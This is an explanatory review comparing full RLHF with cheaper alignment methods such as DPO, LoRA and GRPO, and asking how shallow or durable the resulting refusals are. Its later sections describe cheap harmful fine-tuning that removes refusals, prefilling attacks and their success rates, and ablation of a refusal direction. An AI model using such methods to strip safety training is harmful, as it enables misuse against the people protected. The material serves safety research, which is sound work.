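# Do cheaper alignment methods produce shallower or more fragile safety than full RLHF?

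## Full RLHF, its cheaper substitutes, and how depth and durability are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it to make models helpful and to make them refuse requests that could help someone do harm. The full procedure keeps several large models in memory at once, and one of them has to generate new answers throughout training. Few small teams can afford this, so they use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They often combine the two and add compressed number formats or undersized helper models. DPO has become the default choice for preference training on limited hardware, according to *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation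 in Small Language Models* (2026).

The question is whether refusals learned this way are weaker than those from full RLHF. A team with one or a few GPUs can easily check that its model refuses a list of harmful requests. It is much harder to test whether the model will still refuse after users reword those requests or a customer trains it further on their own data. If cheaper training produces refusals that pass the easy check equally well but fail sooner under these conditions, the team has taken on a risk that its tests don't show. If the refusals hold up equally well, the team has no safety reason to pay for full RLHF.

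### The three stages of full RLHF

Full RLHF follows the procedure OpenAI used to train the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to prompts, about 13,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the model learns to imitate them.

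Next comes the reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single score instead of a next word. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and every ranking yields many pairs of a better and a worse answer. The reward model learns from each pair by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer people preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with weights $\phi$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so a two-point lead in score corresponds to an 88% chance that a person would pick the higher-scoring answer.

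The last stage is online reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model being trained, known as the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy's weights so that better-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

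The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers generated by the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward strange answers that the reward model scores too highly, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

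PPO needs one more model, a critic, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The reward is a single score given at the end of an answer, so it provides little information about which words contributed to it. PPO makes choices more likely when they turn out better than the critic predicted and less likely when they turn out worse. Using the critic's prediction as a baseline makes the updates less noisy. PPO also clips each update. With the InstructGPT setting, once a word's probability has risen or fallen by 20% within a round, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective.

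PPO holds four models in memory. It trains the policy and the critic and keeps the reference and reward models frozen. "Full RLHF" means running all three stages and updating every weight of the policy in the last one.

Two details of InstructGPT complicate treating full RLHF as a gold standard. First, its reward model and critic had 6 billion parameters each, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger ones trained less stably and would have required much more compute, so a small critic was already part of the classic recipe. Second, the contractors who labeled the training data put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and Ouyang and colleagues left training for refusals to later work. Full RLHF on such data will not produce a model that reliably refuses. Practice has also changed since 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of a longer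 post-training process, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### What the substitutes take away

DPO removes the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same objective that PPO maximizes, so that in theory the two share an optimum. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

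Training averages this loss over a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In safety training, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability of an answer under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The two logarithms, multiplied by $\beta$, serve as the reward scores.

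The loss depends only on how the refusal's probability changes relative to the harmful reply's. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful reply. It falls to the same value if the refusal stays equally likely and the harmful reply drops to a quarter of its original probability.

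During DPO, the model assigns probabilities to existing text and generates none of its own. PPO trains on answers sampled from the current policy, known as on-policy data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO, unlike DPO, can therefore use unlabeled prompts and correct answers that lie outside the preference data.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) goes a step further by dropping the reference model. It trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, as SFT does, and adds a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the rejected one.

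LoRA changes something else. It leaves the training loss as it is and restricts which weights can move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that adapting a trained model requires only a simple, low-rank change to each weight matrix. They freeze the original matrix $W$ and replace it in the computation by

$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. The rank $r$ is a small number that the developer picks, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the update. (Many descriptions leave out the scaling and write $W+BA$.) Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, the developer can add the scaled product $BA$ into $W$ so that the finished model runs no slower than the original.

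A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ each hold 131,072 trainable numbers, for a total of 262,144, or one sixty-fourth as many as the full matrix.

LoRA and DPO are independent choices. A team can run DPO on all the weights, or PPO through LoRA.

Quantization stores numbers at lower precision. In a common form, software splits the weights into small groups, divides each group by its largest absolute value, rounds the results to a few evenly spaced levels, and stores the level numbers along with one scale per group. Four bits allow 16 levels, while a 16-bit format allows tens of thousands of values. The effect on safety depends a good deal on which numbers are rounded. Quantizing the policy changes the model that people will use, while quantizing a reward model affects the policy only indirectly, through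 less exact scores. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) quantizes the optimizer's running averages, which are discarded when training ends.

Critics, finally, can shrink or disappear. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, does without one. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that work, and the reward model scores them all. The group's own average then serves as the prediction:

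$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation. The result $\hat{A}_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favors that answer. Four answers with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If every answer in the group is an equally good refusal, the scores don't differ and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty. GRPO keeps both the reward model and the on-policy data, so it is much closer to full RLHF than DPO is.

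### How much memory is at stake

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the bytes stored for each parameter when training with Adam, the usual optimizer. The weight and its gradient, which gives the direction for updating the weight, take two bytes each in 16-bit form. The optimizer also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, at four bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per trained parameter, compared with two for a frozen parameter, which needs only its weight.

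Fully training a model with 7 billion parameters thus takes 112 GB of memory, and holding a frozen one takes 14 GB. PPO with four models of this size trains two and keeps two frozen, which takes 252 GB. DPO trains one and keeps one frozen, which takes 126 GB.

With LoRA, DPO needs a single frozen model. The policy and the reference differ only in the small added matrices, so switching those off turns the policy back into the reference. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used the same trick to save memory in PPO. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of the size in the example above. Adapting these at rank 32 adds about 34 million trainable numbers and takes half a gigabyte of memory. Adapting the other large matrices as well raises the added memory to a little over one gigabyte. The total, including the frozen model, is about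 15 GB.

| Procedure for a 7-billion-parameter policy | Fully trained | Frozen | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all models full size | policy, critic | reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| PPO, critic and reward model of 1 billion parameters | policy, small critic | reference, small reward model | 144 GB |
| GRPO | policy | reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
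| ORPO | policy | none | 112 GB |
| DPO with LoRA | only the added matrices | one shared model | about 15 GB |

Full PPO requires at least four 80 GB GPUs, a common size in data centers, and DPO requires at least two. DPO with LoRA fits on a single 24 GB consumer GPU, and storing the frozen weights in 4 bits would cut memory use to around 5 GB.

All these figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that training must keep for each batch of text. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed about 60 GB for activations, compared with 24 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state. PPO also spends time generating answers, which memory figures don't measure.

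Most of the memory saving comes from LoRA. Switching from PPO to DPO halves memory use, and switching from PPO to GRPO nearly halves it. A team can also save memory without changing the algorithm. The optimizer of Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues needs 7 bytes per trained parameter instead of 16, with no measurable loss on standard vision and language benchmarks. At that rate, PPO with four full-size models needs 126 GB, the same as ordinary DPO. A team that worries about the safety effects of giving up online reinforcement learning can first try other ways to save memory.

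### What "shallow" and "fragile" mean in practice

The papers that introduced these substitutes compared them with the methods they replace on task quality. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as PPO. Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on language understanding and on tasks such as turning questions into database queries. Equal quality on these tasks does not show how robust a model's refusals are.

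Researchers have several ways to find out, and the words "shallow" and "fragile" get attached to all of them.

The most familiar test uses jailbreak prompts. Without changing the model's weights, the tester takes harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly and rewords them or wraps them in other text to get an answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

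In a prefilling test, the tester starts the model's answer with a few words agreeing to a harmful request, then lets the model continue. A model that has learned only to open with an apology may go on to produce the harmful content. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* reviews earlier research that often found this kind of shallowness, with alignment concentrated in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the output.

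Other tests change the model's weights. In benign fine-tuning, the tester trains the model further on harmless data, such as customer-service dialogues or medical questions, and then measures ASR again. The same review lists evidence that safety declines even with this harmless training. This test probably matters most to a company that adapts an open model to its own business. In harmful fine-tuning, the tester trains the model on harmful answers to remove its refusals, and records how many examples or training steps this takes. A model's durability is how much of its safety remains after either kind of fine-tuning.

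The last approach is to examine the network's internals. Researchers measure where safety training changed the model's computation, or disable a small part of it, such as a few neurons or a single direction in its internal signals, and check whether the refusals disappear. If they do, the behavior is concentrated in that part. Concentration isn't harmful in itself, but it may be why a model fails the other tests, though showing this requires separate evidence.

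A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Prompt tests measure how a model behaves with its current weights, while durability tests measure how it behaves after a little more training. A model might refuse every jailbreak in a large collection, yet lose all its refusals after a few steps of further training. Another model's refusals might survive months of harmless fine-tuning but vanish under prefilling because they all depend on the first sentence of the answer. So a finding that DPO leaves models more vulnerable to prefilling would show one kind of shallowness, but not that the refusals wear off faster with further training. No single score can settle whether cheaper alignment methods produce more fragile safety.

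### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of alignment methods should hold everything else constant, starting with the base model, because models differ in what they refuse before any preference training.

The data should match too. DPO and PPO can use the same labeled preferences, which DPO learns from directly and PPO learns from through a reward model. But they can't use the same training text, because PPO trains on answers the model generates during training. Training PPO on a fixed set of answers would remove one of the main differences under study. A sensible comparison would therefore give both methods the same human input and isolate the effect of on-policy data in a separate experiment.

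Durability comparisons can mislead when models start at different levels of safety. Suppose model A answers 2% of harmful requests before benign fine-tuning and 30% after, while model B goes from 20% to 35%. B is more durable because its rate rose by 15 points and A's rose by 28, but A is still the safer model. Researchers can train both models to the same attack success rate (ASR) before the test, or at least report each model's rate before and after.

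Capability and ordinary helpfulness need checking because a broken model looks safe. One that refuses everything, or produces gibberish, has an ASR of zero.

The attack budget also has to be equal. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5% in a study that allows one attempt and 64% in a study that allows 20, even though the model is the same. For fine-tuning tests, the budget covers the number of examples, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

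The learning rate also matters when safety is being trained into a model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that full-parameter training with too high a rate tends to make a model forget what it knew, while LoRA with too low a rate often learns slowly. Using the same rate for both can therefore handicap either method, so the rate needs to be tuned separately for each.

Many studies do not compare the cheaper method with the full version it replaces. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, tests an improved form of DPO only with LoRA at rank 16, and lists as a limitation that nobody has checked whether the advantage persists when all the weights are trained. Such a study can show which LoRA recipe is better, but not what is lost by using LoRA instead of training all the weights.

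A developer can use LoRA or DPO to install refusals, and someone else can later use the same methods to remove them. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested removal, using SFT, DPO and ORPO to undo the safety training of existing models. On Gemma 2, the most resistant of the models, ORPO through rank-16 LoRA raised the unsafety score to 0.80, while SFT of all the weights raised it to only 0.51. This is evidence that ORPO is good at removing refusals installed by Google's training, but it doesn't show whether refusals installed with ORPO would be easy to remove. Testing that would require installing refusals in copies of one base model, some with ORPO and some with full RLHF, and then putting every copy through identical further training.

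## How durable is safety in released models with full post-training?

A cheap method can be called fragile only by comparison with a sturdier one, and the obvious comparison is with models whose developers spent heavily on safety training. If a little further training makes those models stop refusing harmful requests, a cheaper method can be worse only in degree.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models that had gone through RLHF, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and tested them on 330 requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5. Five passes through ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and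 cost less than 20 cents. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, training on ten examples took only five weight updates and raised the rate from 0.3% to 50%, while 50 examples raised it to 80%.

Harmless data also weakened the models' safety, though less. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with ordinary answers, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar dataset, did slightly less damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so it depends partly on how carefully the customer trains the model.

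Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that the size of the largest Llama 2 chat model did not protect its safety training. They trained the model on harmful examples, using LoRA on quantized weights, with one GPU and a budget under 200 dollars. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained one refused 5. Its scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, did not drop. They used LoRA only to remove the refusals, which Meta had trained into the model by other methods.

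Safety training soon became even cheaper to remove. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing it from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under 50 cents, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50.

### Safety in the first few words

A year after the first fine-tuning results, part of the same group proposed an explanation. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training changes mainly how a model begins its answers. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

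$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can make the product small by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose one model begins to comply with a request 0.1% of the time and, once it has begun, continues to the harmful content 90% of the time. For another model, both rates are 3%. Both models give a harmful answer in 0.09% of cases, so an ordinary test won't distinguish them. But if a tester supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, the first model produces harmful content 90% of the time and the second 3%.

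To find out which kind of model developers were producing, Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with the base models they came from, before any safety training. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. Then they fed the same text to the chat model and its base model and computed, at each position $k$,

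$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big]$$

This is the gap between the chat and base models' predictions for the next token, given the request and the part of the harmful answer already written, $y_{<k}$. The gap was far larger over the first few tokens than later on, when the chat model predicted the next words of the harmful answer much as the base model did. Some of that decline might appear with any text, because earlier words limit what can follow, so the behavioral tests are stronger evidence than the curve.

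In one of those tests, the researchers made base models with no safety training begin their answers with a refusal. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of requests that got harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. A base model's training data includes enough refusals from the internet for it to continue one, so safety training needs to supply only the opening. The chat models did rely on stock openings, with 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to these requests beginning with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

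Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never produced harmful content without prefilling. When its response was prefilled with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content for 42.1% of requests. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Harmful fine-tuning follows the same pattern. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest on the opening tokens of the response, and the model's predictions changed most there. Fine-tuning with a constraint that kept the predictions for those tokens nearly unchanged preserved most refusals, which supports the idea that much of the model's safety depends on the opening tokens.

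Their explanation covers both SFT and online reinforcement learning. People who write example answers for SFT don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy writes. Once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so training doesn't penalize how it would continue one. If this explanation is right, on-policy data, one of PPO's main advantages over DPO, does not by itself make safety deep and may matter less here than a team would hope.

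Models newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma have the same weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests, using 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each. An answer counted as harmful only if two separate judge models agreed that it was. The single best kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss (the last with its reasoning step left empty). Kimi-K2-Thinking was this vulnerable even though it was among the models most likely to refuse without prefilling. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

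Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted better than the other models, but 75% of requests still succeeded when testers could choose from all 23 kinds of prefill. They had 115 attempts per request, so the 75% figure applies to a persistent attacker. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests with the same number of attempts and no prefilling.

### Three models under the same attacks

These studies show that expensive safety training can be shallow, but not whether some kinds are less shallow than others. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (NDSS security symposium, 2025), Gong, Ran and colleagues came closer to answering that by attacking three 7-billion-parameter models with different training histories. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-chat with SFT and RLHF. Beaver-7B was trained with Safe RLHF, a variant that scores helpfulness and harm separately and penalizes the model when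 harm gets too high. Mistral-7B-Instruct had only SFT.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on sets of 100 or 10 harmful examples and tested it on 50 harmful questions, with system prompts removed. The table shows the ASR before and after training on one of the 100-example sets and on its 10-example subset.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 10 examples, all weights | 10 examples, LoRA |
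|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2% | 87% | 43% | 91% |
| Beaver-7B | 40% | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64% | 95% | 91% | 89% |

In the first column, SFT plus RLHF comes out ahead of RLHF, and RLHF ahead of SFT, but the models also differ in other ways, each of which could account for a large part of the gap. The three started from different base models, and Beaver's, the original LLaMA, is a generation older than Llama 2. Beaver's safety data came from a single public set, while Meta combined its own safety data with several public ones. Mistral AI put little stress on safety training and relied on a system prompt to bring out cautious behavior, so Mistral-7B-Instruct is a poor test of what SFT can do when a developer uses it to teach refusals.

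The ranking doesn't hold in the later columns. A hundred harmful examples brought all three models to between 86% and 95%. With ten examples, Llama remained clearly the safest when all weights were trained, but the same examples through LoRA brought it to 91%, worse than Beaver. Llama looks more durable than Beaver under one of these ten-example attacks and less durable under the other, so a study that tried only one would have missed the reversal.

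Gong and colleagues point out that safety alignment leaves harmful knowledge in the model and only trains it to withhold that knowledge. Harmful fine-tuning therefore has little new knowledge to add. This may be why the models differ so much less after harmful fine-tuning than before it.

### What developers actually run

Many large developers no longer use full RLHF, at least in the form that InstructGPT made standard, although the comparison so far has assumed that they do. Meta used it for Llama 2, and its report describes a learned reward model and several rounds of rejection sampling, with PPO added in the last round. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to a prompt, and developers train it on the one the reward model scores highest, as in SFT. For Llama 3, Meta kept the reward model and rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO.

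According to the technical reports collected in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Google trained Gemma 3 with reinforcement learning and distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. Alibaba used SFT and reinforcement learning for Qwen3-32B, and distilled the 8B and 14B versions from larger Qwen3 models. Mistral AI does not describe how it trained Ministral-8B.

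The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its data and intermediate models, trained OLMo 2 with the Tülu 3 recipe: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check that a math answer is correct (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Unlike the cheapest version of DPO, Ai2's used partly on-policy data, because some of the answers in its preference pairs came from OLMo 2's own SFT checkpoints.

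Small teams use DPO as a cheaper substitute for full RLHF, but Meta and Ai2 also use it as a regular part of their pipelines. A small team that runs DPO on a downloaded dataset probably differs from Meta more in the amount and freshness of its data than in its loss function. Because large labs use DPO too, findings about "industrially aligned" models are often about DPO and seldom about PPO.

### Newer models after further training

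Heavy safety training has not made recent open models hard to retrain. OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss before releasing the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the model's safety training as extensive, and reports that one more stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts brought refusals close to zero. The model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

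Benign fine-tuning is the more common situation, and Cao and colleagues studied it on a larger scale than earlier work had. They trained eight released chat models with LoRA for 200 updates on 1,600 harmless examples, once for each combination of five datasets and three random seeds. Two judge models labeled the answers to 288 harmful requests. A run counted as weakening refusal if the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, and 66 of the 120 LoRA runs met that threshold. The table shows the seven models whose post-training the paper discusses.

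| Model | Post-training | Compliance before | Runs that weakened refusal, of 15 | Compliance after those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, DPO | 0.7% | 9 | 34–59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | SFT, preference optimization, RL with verifiable rewards | 1.0% | 10 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT, RL | 2.1% | 9 | 13–22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | distillation, RL | 7.3% | 4 | 18–24% |
| Qwen3-14B | distillation | 1.4% | 7 | 13–36% |
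| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 3.1% | 9 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | undisclosed | 24.3% | 9 | 46–92% |

These results do not clearly favor reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, which finished with reinforcement learning, stayed below 25%, while Llama-3.1-8B, whose last stage was DPO, reached 59%. But OLMo-2-13B also finished with reinforcement learning and went as high as 48%, and Qwen3-14B, which had only distillation, did no worse than OLMo. Model size may also explain some of the difference, since Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, and larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to lose less. Cao and colleagues leave a controlled comparison of alignment methods to future work.

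The choice of harmless fine-tuning data made a larger and clearer difference. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on these seven models. Fine-tuning on grade-school math problems or medical exam questions hardly ever did, although the math problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. A company that tests durability with math data alone could conclude that its model is robust, only for a customer to weaken its refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data.

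The same study offers a clue about what the further training damages. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal signals, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including a further 18 in which training had updated every weight. The models therefore still registered that a request was harmful, in the limited sense that a probe can measure. But at the last position before the answer, from which the model computes its first token, the signals for harmful requests shifted toward the harmless side, and the shift was larger the more refusal had weakened. This fits well with the idea that safety depends on the opening of the answer, though the probes show only a correlation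 and the researchers claim no more than that.

### OLMo, one stage at a time

Ai2 releases a checkpoint after every training stage, so its models come closer to a natural experiment than any comparison across companies. The base model and tokenizer stay the same, and only the post-training changes.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) measured twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests and 35.4% of AILuminate requests. In the Instruct line, SFT reduced these rates to 3.0% and 4.8%, but DPO then raised both. After the final reinforcement learning stage, they were 3.9% and 9.8%, so the finished model was less safe than the SFT checkpoint. The Think line, which Ai2 trained to reason at length before answering, ended at 7.6%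 and 15.3%. DPO also made this line less safe.

Each stage brings new data as well as a new method, so these results don't establish that imitation itself installs nearly all of the safety or that DPO itself erodes it. According to *OLMo-Detect*, Ai2 built the preference pairs for OLMo 2 by having GPT-4o rate candidate answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not harmlessness. If the pairs for OLMo 3 are similar, they gave the model little incentive to keep refusing, and the rise reflects what the pairs rewarded. The result may not apply to DPO on pairs that contrast refusals with harmful replies.

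The effect of reinforcement learning on safety likewise depends on what it rewards. Ai2 also released versions of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On SORRY-Bench, their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% for a version trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for a general-purpose one, well above the base model's rate. Online training on a model's own answers can evidently make it less safe.

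The wording of refusals in the training data may also matter. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied the refusal direction of OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a single direction in the model's internal signals whose removal suppresses refusals. Training on the first token of each refusal helps explain where this direction comes from. When refusals keep opening with the same words, the signals behind them are more concentrated and easier to disable. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied openings were associated with refusals that were harder to remove this way.

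None of this measures durability directly. Latif and colleagues tested the OLMo 3 checkpoints as Ai2 released them, without training them further. A direct test would put the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of one OLMo model through the same benign fine-tuning and compare how much safety each loses. This would take fairly little compute, but differences in data between the stages would still confound the comparison.

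### How far released models can take the question

Safety varies by chance among models trained with the same recipe, and a released checkpoint is only one of the models that recipe could have produced. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines models trained with one recipe, SFT and then DPO, but with different random seeds. In post-training the seed changed only the order of the examples, yet the models failed on different jailbreak prompts. Further training adds more variation. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, repeating a run with a new seed changed harmful compliance by as much as 26 points. A gap of 10 points between two companies' models, each measured once, is therefore weak evidence about their methods.

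Pretraining also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports on branches of one model that differed only in the data they saw at the end of pretraining and then received identical SFT and DPO. The branches scored about the same on general capability after SFT, but the late-pretraining data still influenced how they responded to the training that followed. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in all of their pretraining, so a difference in durability between them might have originated there.

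Results from released models still show that full post-training does not reliably produce deep and durable refusals. Llama-2-Chat lost most of its refusals within six updates, and those of gpt-oss dropped to near zero after one more training stage. A team that can't afford PPO is therefore not giving up a protection that well-funded developers demonstrably have. It may still end up with somewhat less durable refusals, but comparisons of released models can't measure that difference.

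## What theory predicts about offline, low-rank and on-policy training

Theory can at least show where to expect a difference between training methods when comparisons of released models fall short. Under ideal conditions, DPO and full RLHF produce the same model, so any safety gap between them must come from a condition that fails in practice.

### Why DPO and RLHF share an optimum

For one prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$, the RLHF objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

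$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Now consider the policy that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

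Substituting that into the objective turns it into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For example, if the reference refuses a request 20% of the time and complies otherwise, and a refusal scores 0.3 points higher than compliance, then $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^3$, about 20, and the optimal policy refuses 83% of the time.

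DPO uses the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward model's loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Substituting the formula for $r$ into this difference cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, and leaves only the terms with the ratios of policy to reference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and taking the negative logarithm of the probability gives the DPO loss.

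DPO therefore fits a reward model to the preferences, using the policy itself as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this restriction loses no generality in principle. For any reward function, some policy expresses the same rewards apart from an added amount that depends only on the prompt, and that amount affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

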